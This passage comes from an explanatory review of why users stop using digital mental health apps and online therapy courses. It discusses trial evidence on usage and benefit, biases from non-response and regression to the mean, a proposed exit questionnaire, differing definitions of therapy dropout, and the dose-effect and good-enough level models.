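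This is weak evidence about leaving early, because both groups finished similar shares of the tasks and one was just faster. The loss after two months is more relevant, since it means a good score on the last day of a programme may not last. Eberle and colleagues also tested whether their two groups were separate kinds of people and found no good evidence that they were. A clustering program can divide people who differ only by degree, so a label such as "efficient engagers" may describe one end of a range rather than a distinct type of user.

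None of these researchers controlled how much anyone used a programme. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, a six-week trial that randomly assigned 540 American adults to one of two versions of the same CBT course. One was an app called Limbic Care, in which a chatbot built on large language models delivered the exercises and offered open conversation. The other was a digital workbook. Several of the researchers worked for the app's maker.

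| Average over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in GAD-7 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

People with the app spent nearly four times as long on it as the workbook group spent on the workbook, but improved no more. About 10% of the workbook group printed the workbook at some point, so the log misses some of their use. Within each group, people who spent longer than the median improved roughly 0.15 points a week faster on the GAD-7.

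McFadyen and colleagues take the link between use and benefit within the groups as a sign that both versions helped. The link could also come from differences in motivation or free time. Random assignment removes such differences between the two groups, and the link disappeared in the comparison between them.

Another possibility is that users spent much of the extra time on activities that don't reduce symptoms. Users who completed more of the app's guided sessions had larger falls in anxiety, but the number of messages they sent in open conversation made no clear difference. If that holds for other conversational agents, users could halve their chatting without losing any benefit, and minutes of conversation would be an even poorer guide to benefit than modules finished.

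### Where heavier users did better

The opposing evidence comes mostly from structured programmes. In *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression*, Smith and colleagues found that nine of fourteen studies favoured heavier use. The paper covers 94 studies, so most of them either didn't test the link or didn't report it. Enrique, Palacios and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Usage and Outcomes of an Internet-Based Intervention*, point out that such studies often measure use differently, which makes a simple count hard to interpret.

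Whether app usage predicts improvement can depend on how usage is measured. Sanatkar and colleagues describe a trial of an online depression programme for people with cardiovascular disease, in which the number of activities per visit predicted improvement but total time and total modules did not. *Digital Cognitive Behavior Therapy Intervention for Depression and Anxiety*, a study of a Vida Health programme, reports that people who engaged more in the first 12 weeks improved more in both depression and anxiety. Its engagement score included consultations with a human therapist and messages to that therapist, so it partly measures how much therapy people had.

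The most striking result in favour of heavy use comes from a workplace trial. In *Selective Prevention of Depression in Workers Using a Smartphone App*, Deady, Collins and colleagues (2023) recruited stressed Australian workers who were not depressed. They gave 1,053 workers an app called Anchored, with 30 short daily challenges, and 1,031 a website with general health information. Over six months, the app made no difference to how many people became depressed (about 10% with the app and 9% with the website). But among the 140 people who completed more than 20 challenges, only 1.1% had depression at one month, compared with 9.0% of the website group. That advantage had gone by three months, although smaller benefits for symptoms lasted to six.

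Deady and colleagues conclude that the app works when people use it enough, but warn that participants were not assigned to use it heavily. The results for the whole groups support this warning. If the app had cut the rate from 9.0% to 1.1% among the heaviest 13% of users and done nothing for anyone else, the rate for the whole app group at one month would have been about 8%. But the app and website groups barely differed at that point, which implies a rate of around 10% among the lighter app users, slightly worse than with the website.

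A gap of one percentage point is roughly what we'd expect if the app had mainly separated out people who were going to stay well anyway, because they also found it easier to do a challenge every day. The gap could easily be chance, though, so it doesn't prove this explanation. The website group must also have contained people who were going to stay well, but nobody could identify them because they had no challenges to complete.

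### Who is left to give a score

Every result above comes from people who gave at least some scores. They may have fared differently from the people who gave none, so the results could overstate or understate the average improvement. Suppose 100 people start with a PHQ-9 score of 12. If half improve to 6 and half stay at 12, the true average fall is 3 points.

| Who answers the second questionnaire | Average score among those who answer | Apparent fall |
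|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9 | 3 |
| 25 who improved and 5 who didn't | 7 | 5 |
| 5 who improved and 25 who didn't | 11 | 1 |

The programme looks better than it is when disappointed people like Joel have stopped answering (middle row), and worse than it is when people like Marta have stopped (last row). An analyst who sees only the answers can't tell which row applies.

The problem of missing scores is worst for people who stop using the app, the group this question is about. Someone who leaves in the first week and ignores every email contributes only one score, from the day they signed up. Sanatkar and colleagues acknowledge that their samples leave out people who hardly used myCompass after the first questionnaire. Statistical methods can fill in the missing scores, but only by making assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

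### Signing up at a low point

People also tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad. Suppose Joel's GAD-7 score is usually about 9 but ranges from 6 in a good fortnight to 13 in a bad one. He installs the app in a bad fortnight. Two months later, his score will most likely be near 9 again, even if the app did nothing and nothing else has changed. That is a fall of 4 points, which Chien and colleagues count as clinical improvement on the GAD-7.

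This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. For a group, the simplest version of the calculation is:

expected later score = average + *r* × (first score − average)

Here, *r* is the correlation between two measurements of the same people, and the average is that of the population they come from. If the average is 6 and *r* is 0.6, people who score 11 at sign-up will score about 9 later without any treatment. We can expect scores that start further above average to fall more, which may explain part of the larger drop among Woebot's efficient engagers.

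The workplace trial gives some idea of how large such changes can be. Over six months, average GAD-7 scores fell by 2.6 points in the group with the app and by 2.2 in the group with a website that had no therapeutic exercises. The website group therefore improved about 85% as much as the app group. Besides regression to the mean, some participants probably got used to the pandemic, which was reaching Australia when they joined in March and April 2020. The website may also have helped a little.

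The app group in Deady and colleagues' trial clearly improved, though about half of its members completed three challenges or fewer. Without the website group for comparison, many of these light users might have looked like e-attainers. The myCompass, Woebot and SilverCloud studies had no such comparison group, so their light users' improvement could have the same explanation.

### Leaving because of improvement

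Researchers usually look for a *dose-response* relationship, in which more use brings more benefit. But people choose how much to use an app, and they may stop because they feel better. Similarly, therapy researchers use the term "good-enough level" for the point at which clients decide they have improved enough to end treatment.

Suppose three people each want their symptom score to fall by 5 points, and each leaves as soon as it does. One needs two modules, one needs five and the third needs eight. Every module helped, but a chart of improvement against modules completed would be flat because all three improved by the same amount. The chart would also be flat if the programme were useless and everyone's score drifted back towards their average regardless of how many modules they completed. The equal improvement in myCompass fits either explanation, and we can't tell from the usage data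 which is right.

People also leave because they aren't improving, which makes the link between use and benefit look stronger. If one person gives up after two modules and another, who finds the exercises helpful, finishes eight, heavy users will look better off even if six more modules would not have helped the first person at all. Any real programme has both graduates and dropouts, and the overall link between use and benefit depends partly on the mix. A weak link could mean that many people graduated, that the programme does little, or both.

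It would help to know whether symptoms improved before use fell. With weekly questionnaires, Marta's score would have started falling before her use did, while Joel's use would have fallen as his score stayed high. The SilverCloud patients answered questionnaires every two weeks and the Limbic participants every week, so such data exist, but the main comparisons in both studies use overall patterns or totals of use. Even if a person's score fell before their use did, that wouldn't show that the person had graduated, because a bad stretch that ended by itself could produce the same sequence.

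## What people who stopped say about why

Researchers can only guess from usage logs and symptom scores why somebody stopped using an app, so a few teams have asked people who stopped. Some say they had got what they needed. But most never reply, and those who do may be polite, forgetful or wrong about how well they are coping.

### Leaving a course for insomnia

Simon, Steinmetz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring dropout in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia*, followed 233 German patients through a demanding eight-module iCBT course. The second module introduced sleep restriction, which means spending less time in bed so that sleep becomes less broken. People often feel worse on it at first. The suggested pace was one module a week. Simon and colleagues counted the 103 patients (44.2%) who hadn't finished seven modules within twelve weeks as dropouts.

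They emailed a dropout survey to all 103 people, and 38 answered, 33 of them in full. The trial's regular follow-up questionnaires also asked whether people had stopped early, and 37 people gave reasons there, including 11 who also answered the dropout survey.

In the dropout survey, 65.4% agreed that daily life had distracted them too much, 46.4% that they had trouble resuming after a long break, and 43.5% that the course wasn't helping their sleep. The follow-up questionnaires used a different list of reasons, from which people most often chose work duties (40.5%), content that wasn't useful (32.4%) and lack of motivation (29.7%). These percentages all come from small groups. The three dropout-survey figures match 17 people out of 26, 13 out of 28 and 10 out of 23. Those totals are lower than the 33 respondents, perhaps because the calculation left out neutral answers. If so, the true shares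 were lower.

Only 8–10% said they had stopped because they had improved enough. The article gives no counts, but 8% of 37 is three people and 10% of 38 is about four, and some of them may have answered both surveys. Simon and colleagues conclude that people do stop for this reason, though not often, and that nobody yet knows whether people who improve this quickly stay well.

The survey's first question was whether people still intended to finish, and 25 of the 38 said yes, so about two thirds of these "dropouts" didn't think they had left. Nine of the 25 went on to complete all eight modules, one completed seven, and the other 15 completed fewer. The label was therefore premature for some people, though intending to finish was a poor predictor of finishing. Across the whole trial, 130 patients had finished at least seven modules within twelve weeks, but 144 eventually finished all eight,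 so at least 14 of the 103 dropouts completed the whole course late.

Patients' behavior in the first week predicted dropout better than their stated intentions. Each extra day a patient took over the first module raised the odds of dropping out by 16%, and each extra sleep diary entry that week lowered them by 27%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a patient with three diary entries had a 50% chance of dropping out, the same ratio per entry would give a patient with seven entries a chance of about 22%, and a patient with none about 72%. None of the factors Simon and colleagues measured before the course predicted dropout, including age, insomnia severity, and depression.

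A service could use these signs to spot people who are likely to fall behind, but the signs don't show why people do. The first module contains only education and goal setting, so first-week data come too early to show whether the treatment worked. Simon and colleagues ran many exploratory tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they want other studies to replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

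### What the missing answers could hide

The 8–10% covers only the people who replied to the survey. Suppose four of those 38 had improved enough. If none of the 65 people who ignored the survey had improved enough, the true share would be 4 out of 103, or about 4%. If all 65 had, it would be 69 out of 103, or 67%.

The follow-up questionnaires narrow this range. If everyone who gave reasons in them was among the 103, 64 of the 103 gave a reason in one survey or the other. Counting the remaining 39 first as dissatisfied and then as satisfied gives a range of roughly 4% to 45%.

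The width of the range always equals the share of people who gave no reason. Surveying ten times as many leavers would not narrow it unless a larger proportion replied. Most studies get fewer replies than Simon and colleagues did.

In *Internet-Delivered Interpersonal Psychotherapy Versus Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2013), Donker, Bennett and colleagues tested three self-guided programmes for depression on 1,843 people, 1,294 of whom dropped out. Of those, 1,248 (96%) gave no reason. The other 46 mentioned technical problems, lack of time, feeling too depressed to do the work, too much text, and examples that weren't relevant to them. The published list of reasons doesn't include getting better.

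These people dropped out of the study, but many had not given up on the programme early. Of the 732 people who finished at least half of their programme, only 476 answered the final questionnaire. The other 256 make up about a fifth of the dropouts. Some of them may have been pleased with what they learned and seen no point in filling in another form.

In *Nonusage Attrition of Adolescents in an mHealth Promotion Intervention* (2022), Maenhout, Peuters and colleagues gave 186 Flemish pupils aged 12 to 15 an app meant to improve their mental health through sleep, exercise and regular breakfasts. They texted a short questionnaire to any pupil who hadn't used the app for three weeks. Of the 175 pupils they sent it to, 44 (25%) completed it, despite a reminder of the cinema tickets on offer for taking part. Pupils on the academic track, who had also kept using the app for longer, were more likely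 to reply, so the replies overrepresent the kind of pupil the app suited best.

Only one of these studies collected reasons from everyone who dropped out. Kaufmann, Baldofski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons for non-participation and dropout in a longitudinal study*, gave 57 psychiatric outpatients in Leipzig a self-help app for four weeks. When someone missed a whole week or asked to withdraw, a researcher phoned them straight away, and all 17 dropouts agreed to talk. They gave nearly three reasons each on average. Six said their health problems were too severe, five that the content didn't suit them and five that they had no incentive to use the app, but none said they had stopped because they felt better.

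That fully answers the question for these 17 people, but they were ill enough to be in treatment at a university hospital and had the app as an extra for only a month, so it would be surprising if many of them had stopped needing it. Even if one in ten people who quit under these conditions were satisfied, a group of 17 would include no satisfied people about one time in six.

| Survey | People who stopped | Gave reasons | Satisfied, by their own account | Possible true share |
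|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, dropout survey | 103 | 38 | About 4 | 4–67% |
| Maenhout and colleagues | 175 | 44 | 16 | 9–84% |
| Donker and colleagues | 1,294 | 46 | None listed | 0–96% |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0% |

The upper ends of the ranges are hard to believe because they assume that everyone who ignored the survey was content. Some evidence contradicts this. In the trial by Donker and colleagues, dropouts had started with worse depression scores than those who stayed, though only by 1.26 points on a 60-point scale. In Leipzig, the dropouts' average mood in the first twelve days looked better than that of the people who stayed, but Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the most unwell had already stopped recording their mood and so were missing from the average. The true share is probably nearer the bottom of each range than the top, but only contacting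 a random sample of the users who didn't respond could show how near.

### Satisfied and dissatisfied leavers compared

Surveys can show how common each reason is, but they show little about the people who gave it. For *Dropout From an Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Intervention for Adults With Depression* (2021), Lawler, Earley and colleagues interviewed 15 people by phone for 27 to 67 minutes each. All 15 had used SilverCloud's iCBT courses through England's National Health Service as part of a trial. They counted as dropouts because they had received fewer than six reviews, which are written comments from a supporter on the patient's work.

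Five of the people who stopped had felt ready to leave. Eight gave negative reasons: they weren't in a state to take anything in, other things in their lives got in the way, or this kind of therapy didn't suit them. Two gave no reason for their loss of motivation. Lawler and colleagues report how many people had each experience mostly as a range, such as "5–7 of 8", instead of an exact count.

| | Felt ready to leave (5 people) | Negative reasons (8 people) |
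|---|---|---|
| Share of modules each person completed | 25%, 30%, 38%, 40%, 88% | 10%, 13%, 30%, 38%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Median share | 38% | 44% |
| Mean share | 44% | 36% |
| Used the course regularly and productively | 5 | 1–4 |
| Felt supported by their supporter | 5 | 1–4 |
| Were happy with how the support ended | 5 | 0 |
| Would have preferred to meet face to face | 0 | 5–7 |
| Said their symptoms had improved | 5 | 5–7 |
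| Used CBT techniques in everyday life | 3–4 | 5–7 |

The number of modules completed does not distinguish satisfied leavers from dissatisfied ones. The median satisfied leaver had completed slightly less of the course than the median dissatisfied one, but the satisfied group had the higher mean because one person in it had finished seven of the eight modules. A rule that counts people as successes once they have completed half the course would have counted one of the five satisfied leavers and four of the eight dissatisfied ones.

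The groups differed much more in how they had used the course and how they got on with their supporter. Most of the dissatisfied group had used the course because they felt obliged to, or when they felt low. One said it "felt like a tick box exercise". They had also more often started treatment because of stressful events, such as a husband leaving, and the same events may have made it harder to continue.

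But the last two rows matter most for identifying graduation. At least five of the eight dissatisfied leavers said that their symptoms had improved, and at least five were using what they had learned. Someone can leave in irritation because they disliked typing messages to a stranger, yet still handle worry better than before. A person's reason for stopping therefore doesn't settle whether they can manage, and a service has to ask about the two separately.

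One satisfied leaver described something close to Marta's bus ride. A week after her father died, she deliberately wore the same outfit again to prove to herself that her clothes had nothing to do with his death. She had completed three of the ten modules. Another left after two modules and one review, saying she had got what she needed. At the start of the trial she had met the criteria for depression, panic disorder, generalised anxiety and social anxiety. She may well have been right, but Lawler and colleagues report no later symptom scores for her or any of the others.

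The groups had five and eight people, so one different answer can change a row of the table. The questions were also open-ended, so a person who didn't mention feeling supported may still have felt it. And people who feel well may remember their supporter and the ending more kindly, in which case the good ending is a result of their satisfaction and not a sign that could have predicted it.

The figure of five out of 13 also can't be used to estimate how common satisfied leavers are. Lawler and colleagues considered only people who had completed at least one module, which excluded those who left earliest. They found 27 who qualified, invited 21 and interviewed the 15 who agreed.

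None of the 15 had completed the treatment as the trial defined it, so there was nobody to compare them with. Koelen, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Dropout and completion in iCBT for university students*, interviewed both 11 students who completed a course and 21 who left early or midway. The comparison is useful because complaints such as a lack of time explain little if the people who finished were just as busy.

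### Stopping without deciding to

Many people who stop responding haven't formed a judgment about the app. For *Investigating the Role of Situational Disruptors in Engagement*, Bhattacharjee, Williams and colleagues (2025) sent daily text messages for eight weeks to 20 Americans with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety, and interviewed nearly all of them midway, at the end or both. On average, participants replied on 93% of days in the first week and 47% in the eighth.

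Some participants gradually stopped because the messages had become predictable. Others stopped abruptly although they liked the programme. Two students found it valuable but stopped when coursework and final exams took up their time. A mother of two said it was really helpful, but she was also studying and working, and spent any free hour on housework. One participant caught COVID, missed a few days of messages and then quit because catching up seemed daunting.

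In that last case, a pause became an abandonment without the person ever deciding that the programme had failed. This fits what Simon and colleagues found. Trouble resuming after a break was the second most common reason, with 11 people mentioning illness and eight a holiday. Asking people like these why they stopped implies that they decided to, which they may not have done.

Past users often expect to return, too. *Characteristics Associated With the Use of the Mindfulness Meditation App Headspace* surveyed people offered the app for free in a public scheme and found that 51.6% of 570 past users intended to use it again. These intentions may not be reliable, since most of the German insomnia patients who meant to finish did not.

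Bhattacharjee and colleagues then asked 25 other people, all under stress, how such programmes could handle interruptions. One participant said that losing a streak made them want to give up the programme entirely. Another suggested letting users mark days when they will be busy, so that the programme gives them smaller tasks, perhaps choosing an emoji for their mood instead of writing a full diary entry. Marked days would also help with telling departures apart, because if a user had marked two weeks of exams, the data would already show why they were inactive.

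### Politeness, hindsight and feeling better

People who do reply may not give the real reason. More than 90% of the respondents in the insomnia survey agreed with statements about their motivation and intention to do the course, yet few finished it. Simon and colleagues suspect that some gave the answer they thought was expected. Kaufmann and colleagues make a similar point about patients who declined to join their study and cited a lack of time, which is an easy thing to tell a researcher. "I got what I needed" is an equally polite reason to give for leaving. If politeness affects these surveys, it probably makes satisfied leavers look more common than they are and hides some people who thought the app was no good.

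Memory also distorts the reasons people give. Lawler and colleagues recruited their interviewees at the trial's six-month or nine-month follow-up. Suppose Joel gave up on the app, and his panic attacks faded a month later when he changed jobs. In the week he stopped, he would have said the app was useless, but nine months later, when he felt fine, he might sincerely remember stopping because he was getting better.

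The way researchers group the answers can also change the result several-fold. When Höfer and colleagues asked German app users whether they had stopped because they already had the effect they wanted, 6.5% strongly agreed, 11.9% rather agreed and 17.2% said it partly applied. The share of satisfied leavers is therefore 6.5%, 18% or 36%, depending on which answers researchers count. Someone who answered "partly applies" may have got only some of the effect they wanted and then lost patience.

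The hardest problem is that people can sincerely but wrongly believe they need no help. In the Flemish study, 16 of the 44 pupils who replied (36%) agreed that they had stopped because they already lived healthily enough. Yet at the start, 91% of all the pupils given the app fell short of the recommended hour of exercise a day, 71% slept less than the recommended eight hours and about half skipped breakfast on some days. Maenhout and colleagues consider e-attainment unlikely because the pupils had barely used the app. In the first week, the median pupil spent less than a minute and a half on the app's main component, where pupils set and tracked goals.

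The wording of the item made this worse, because a pupil could agree that he already lived healthily enough whether he had been healthy before he saw the app or had changed his habits because of it. The Headspace survey has the same ambiguity. The 12.8% of past users who said they no longer needed the app could have learned to meditate alone, got through a bad month or never needed it much. Another 34.7% said they were already using other strategies and resources, and 29.3% said they had only wanted to try the app.

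### A better exit question

A service can avoid some of these problems by changing when it asks and what it asks. The studies above waited very different lengths of time. Kaufmann and colleagues phoned after one silent week, Maenhout and colleagues texted after three, and Simon and colleagues sent their survey after the twelve weeks ended. Asking early reaches people while they remember why they stopped and may still reply, but it also reaches many who are only pausing. Asking later reaches fewer people who are only pausing, but those who have stopped remember less and are less likely to reply.

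The simplest answer is to ask twice, and to ask about goals before either. These questions would take most people under a minute in total:

| When | Question | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|
| At sign-up | What would you most like to be able to handle better? | A few words of the user's own |
| After a silence that is long for this user | Are you taking a break, or have you finished with the app? | Taking a break; finished; not sure |
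| In the same message | What was the main reason? | One choice, in random order: it wasn't helping; I felt too unwell; life got in the way; I couldn't get access; I found other help; I'd got what I came for; something else |
| In the same message | Think of the last time the problem came up. What happened? | I handled it with something I learned here; I handled it another way; I couldn't handle it; it hasn't come up |
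| Three months later | The same question about the last time | The same choices |

Recording the goal at the start keeps the user from unknowingly revising it later to fit how things turned out. The first question after the gap in use lets people say they haven't left. Comparing a gap with the user's own earlier gaps would still flag Marta as soon as she started using the app less often, but here a false alarm takes only a few seconds of her time.

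Asking for one main reason avoids the many partial agreements that make the German figures so hard to interpret. Randomizing the order of the answers stops the flattering one from always coming first. The message should say that no answer will affect the person's access or treatment, as the Leipzig researchers told their patients, and people should be able to answer with a tap, without logging in. It shouldn't congratulate anyone on finishing or ask whether the app helped, since both invite a polite yes. Anyone who answers that they felt too unwell or couldn't handle the problem should be offered help straight away.

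The question about the last time is the most informative. A specific event is harder to misremember than a general sense of being better, and the answers distinguish people who would answer the usual question the same way. Marta would say she handled the panic on the bus with something she had learned, while Joel would say he couldn't handle his last attack. In the version where he changes jobs and the attacks fade, he would say the problem hasn't come up, and staff would know they can't yet tell whether he could handle an attack. If the attacks have returned when he is asked again three months later, his answer will show how he coped.

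Nobody has tested this set of questions, and it would depend on people being honest about themselves. A service would also learn little about people who never reply, although a one-tap message should get more replies than the 35 items Simon and colleagues used. A service that publishes its results should report how many people didn't answer and the range of results possible given those missing answers, as in the table of surveys above.

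Almost all of this evidence comes from courses, scripted messages and exercise apps, where researchers could ask why somebody hadn't finished. People who talk to an open-ended agent have nothing to finish, so the question about taking a break probably matters more for them. Exams, illness and childcare will still interrupt them. In the insomnia survey, 39.3% found the course too impersonal. An agent that answers at once might seem less so, but people may also find it harder to criticise an agent directly once they have confided in it. It would be safer for the service to send the exit questions in a plain message than for the agent to ask them in conversation.

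## Early leavers in face-to-face and blended therapy

Exit surveys depend on people remembering how they were doing when they left. Psychotherapy researchers often have better evidence, because many clinics ask clients to complete a short symptom questionnaire at every session or every other session. When a client stops coming, the last score may be only a week or two old. These scores could show how early leavers were doing around the time they left, but researchers don't agree on who counts as an early leaver.

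### Who counts as a dropout

*The one that got away* (2026), a study of how therapists feel when a patient suddenly stops coming, lists four methods that Hatchett and Park described for identifying dropouts. The therapist can judge that the client left too soon. Alternatively, researchers can count as a dropout anyone who missed the last scheduled session, anyone who attended fewer than a set number of sessions, or anyone who never came back after the intake appointment.

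Counting sessions gives every researcher the same answer, but somebody has to decide how many sessions are enough, as with a six-module target. *I Just Stopped Going* (2019), a study of depressed adolescents, notes that using the therapist's judgement avoids this problem because it works for treatment of any length. But therapists apply different standards, and *Young People Who Meaningfully Improve Are More Likely to Mutually Agree* (2021) points out that they often find it hard to tell how a client is responding.

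The choice can change the dropout rate more than fivefold. Pannekoek, Byrne and Fursland (2013), in *Definition of dropout affect rates, predictors and outcomes*, applied four definitions to the same 249 people having CBT for eating disorders:

| Who counts as a dropout | Share of clients |
|---|---|
| Left within 30 days | 10% |
| Left before ten sessions | 26% |
| Left without the therapist's agreement | 40% |
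| Left before the prescribed number of sessions | 56% |

The definitions also often classified the same client differently, and only the therapist's judgement was related to how well clients did. These differences in definition help explain why average dropout rates in meta-analyses of psychotherapy range from about 19% to 46%, according to *Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting* (2023).

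*Blended therapy* combines sessions with a therapist and online exercises, and patients can drop out of either. Eicher, Fenski and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and reporting treatment dropout in blended therapy for mental health*, applied five definitions of dropout to 147 German patients. Counting everyone who left any assigned online material unfinished gave a dropout rate of 92%. The rate was 67% when based on therapists' answers to the question "Was the therapy ended earlier than originally planned?" The lowest rate, 48%, came from counting only patients who had ended early and also completed less than half of the online material. But that definition left 40% of patients unclassified, because they met only one of the two conditions. All these rates are unusually high because most people in the trial were still in therapy when data collection ended, and Eicher and colleagues had to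 leave them out.

Patients whose therapists said therapy had ended early improved about as much as the others. Over six months, their average PHQ-8 score fell from 12.8 to 9.1, while the average for those who completed therapy fell from 11.2 to 7.8. One likely reason is that, as Eicher and colleagues acknowledge, the question therapists answered covers both patients who gave up and patients who got better ahead of schedule. Pannekoek and colleagues asked whether the therapist had agreed to the ending, which keeps most satisfied early finishers out of the dropout group. This difference in wording may explain why therapists' answers were related to outcome in Pannekoek and colleagues' study but not clearly in Eicher and colleagues'.

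### Measuring whether somebody improved

Hatchett and Park also defined leaving too early by the client's outcome. *Young People Who Meaningfully Improve Are More Likely to Mutually Agree* quotes their definition as leaving "before obtaining a requisite level of improvement or completing therapy goals". By this definition, someone who has improved a lot and leaves after three sessions is not a dropout. To apply it, a researcher needs a rule for how much improvement is enough.

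Most use the *reliable change index*, which Jacobson and Truax published in 1991. It compares the change in a person's score with the change that measurement error could produce:

RC = (x₂ − x₁) / S_diff

S_diff = √(2 × SE²)

SE = s × √(1 − r)

x₁ is the first score and x₂ is the last. The standard deviation, *s*, measures how widely scores vary between people, and *r* is the questionnaire's reliability, which would be 1 if scores contained no error. *s* and *r* determine SE, the typical error in one score. The formula doubles SE² because both scores contain error.

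Suppose a client's PHQ-9 score falls from 16 to 8, with illustrative values of 5 for *s* and 0.84 for *r*. SE is 5 × √0.16, or 2 points, and S_diff is √8, or about 2.83. The index is (8 − 16) / 2.83, or about −2.83. Measurement error alone would push the index beyond 1.96 in either direction only about one time in twenty, so the drop is a reliable improvement.

With these values, the smallest fall that counts as improvement is 1.96 × 2.83, or about 5.5 points. PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so in practice the fall must be at least 6. If *r* were 0.89, a fall of 5 would be enough. Researchers who choose different reliability figures can therefore disagree about whether the same person improved.

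A client whose score falls from 24 to 16 has improved reliably, and by as much as the client who went from 16 to 8, but still has fairly severe depression. Jacobson and Truax therefore added a second test, which requires the person to start in the range typical of patients and finish in the range typical of healthy people. With a cut-off of 10 on the PHQ-9, the client who went from 16 to 8 passes both tests. Somebody who went from 11 to 8 passes only the second, since a fall of 3 could be measurement error. Therapy researchers call passing both tests *reliable and clinically significant improvement*, and often shorten this to "recovery".

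Even the client who passes both still has mild symptoms at 8 points. The tests also can't show what caused the improvement.

### Two models of when people leave

In the *dose-effect model*, therapy sessions are doses, and each adds less improvement than the one before. According to *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* (2019), Howard and colleagues proposed the model in 1986 and estimated that about 50% of patients had measurably improved by session 8 and about 75% by session 26. Later critics found much slower progress in ordinary clinics, where 20% of patients improved over an average of five sessions.

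In 1996, Barkham, Stiles and colleagues proposed the rival *good-enough level model*, in which people leave once they have improved enough for their purposes, like the three people in the earlier example who each wanted a 5-point fall. Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham (2021), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the good-enough level (GEL) literature*, set out what each model predicts:

| | Dose-effect | Good-enough level |
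|---|---|---|
| How are length and progress linked? | The number of sessions determines progress | Progress determines the number of sessions |
| Do people who have fewer sessions improve faster? | No | Yes |
| Do people who have more sessions improve more? | Yes | No, or they improve less |

The models are hard to tell apart in data pooled across clients. Suppose ten clients each improve at their own steady pace and leave once they feel well enough. Four need two sessions, three need four, two need six and one needs eight. The share who have recovered is 40% after two sessions, 70% after four, 90% after six and 100% after eight. Each pair of sessions adds fewer recoveries than the last, as in the dose-effect curve, although no client's own progress slowed down.

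Now add ten clients who give up without recovering, most of them early:

| Sessions attended | Recovered and left | Gave up | Recovery rate, leaving out those who gave up | Recovery rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 67% |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A researcher who studies all clients will find that longer therapy goes with better results, but length will make no difference if the study includes only those who left satisfied.

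Real studies split similarly. Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, studied British primary care clients who had one to twelve sessions and a planned ending, which roughly means that client and therapist agreed to stop or completed the planned course. Among the 1,472 clients who started in the clinical range, 88% of those who had one session recovered, compared with 62% of those who had twelve.

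Bone and colleagues pooled this study with two others limited to planned endings and found a correlation of −0.63 between the number of sessions and recovery. In two studies that didn't separate planned endings from unplanned ones, the correlation was +0.47. Across all five it was −0.24, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that the difference comes from early dropouts, as in the table above. That is plausible, but all three studies of planned endings were British and the other two were American, so differences between the countries' services could also contribute.

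These correlations also look stronger than they are, because most of them compare the recovery rates of whole groups, one for each number of sessions, which hides how much individuals vary. Among 17,490 clients of an American university counselling centre, Nielsen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.008 between individual change and the number of sessions.

The prediction about speed has more support. In all nine studies that tested it, people who had fewer sessions improved faster on overall measures. This affects how analysts should treat missing scores, which can belong to people who, like Marta, improved quickly and left. When Gottfredson and colleagues reanalysed one of these studies and allowed for quick responders leaving first, they found that the usual methods had underestimated how fast clients improve.

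Only one study in the review randomly assigned people to a length of therapy. At session eight, clients who had been promised eight sessions had improved more on a depression measure than clients who were halfway through sixteen, though not on a measure of problems with other people. Quick responders leaving early can't explain this, because the lengths were assigned at random. Perhaps people work faster when they know the end is close, a possibility neither model includes.

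Bone and colleagues conclude that both models are partly right. People improve at different speeds and often stop when they have had enough therapy, but most who improve do so within about 20 sessions. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a depression guideline, recommends 12 to 16 sessions for most people, but states that the link between the number of sessions and improvement "remains unclear".

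None of the 15 studies in the review tested the models in internet therapy, and nobody seems to have published such a test since. The good-enough level model fits the SilverCloud patients who used their course heavily and then stopped quickly, but sorting people by their pattern of use doesn't test the model.

"Good enough" is also a lower standard than graduation. Kivlighan and colleagues found that clients who ended therapy early tended to have improved in general well-being, but not in symptoms or in how they coped with daily life. People may leave once they feel better, before much else has changed. The model can explain why they stop, but it doesn't predict whether they will cope with the next difficult period.

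### How dropouts were doing when they left

The good-enough level studies with the clearest results left out dropouts, but a few other studies covered them directly. *Is Dropout After a First Psychotherapy Visit Always a Bad Outcome?* (2012) used satisfaction surveys that an American health plan mailed to members after a first visit to a therapist. Of the 2,666 who replied, 906 (34%) did not go back to that therapist within 45 days.

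| | Did not return (906) | Returned (1,760) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of 0 to 4 out of 10 | 8% | Under 1% |
| Satisfaction of 10 out of 10 | 37% | 31% |
| Lowest level of improvement | 8% | 2% |
| Highest level of improvement | 44% | 30% |

People who left after one visit were more likely than those who returned to report a very good result, and also more likely to report a very bad one. Mean improvement was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.17 for those who left and 4.07 for those who returned, on a scale from 1 to 5. A service that looked only at the average would have missed the leavers, about a quarter of them, who said they were no better or had got worse.

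Only about 40% of people returned the survey. If leavers also replied at that rate, the true share of them who felt much better could be from about 18% to 78%. According to the study, some people may also have recovered without the therapist's help. Others may have gone to a different therapist, which the 45-day rule would count as leaving.

Symptom scores give firmer evidence than a single question about improvement. *High rates of PTSD treatment dropout* (Szafranski, Smith and colleagues, 2017) combined two American trials of treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in women who had survived rape or other violence. Of the 321 women, 195 attended every session, 50 never started, and 23 left after one session, before the trials measured symptoms again. The remaining 53 dropped out but had at least one later symptom score.

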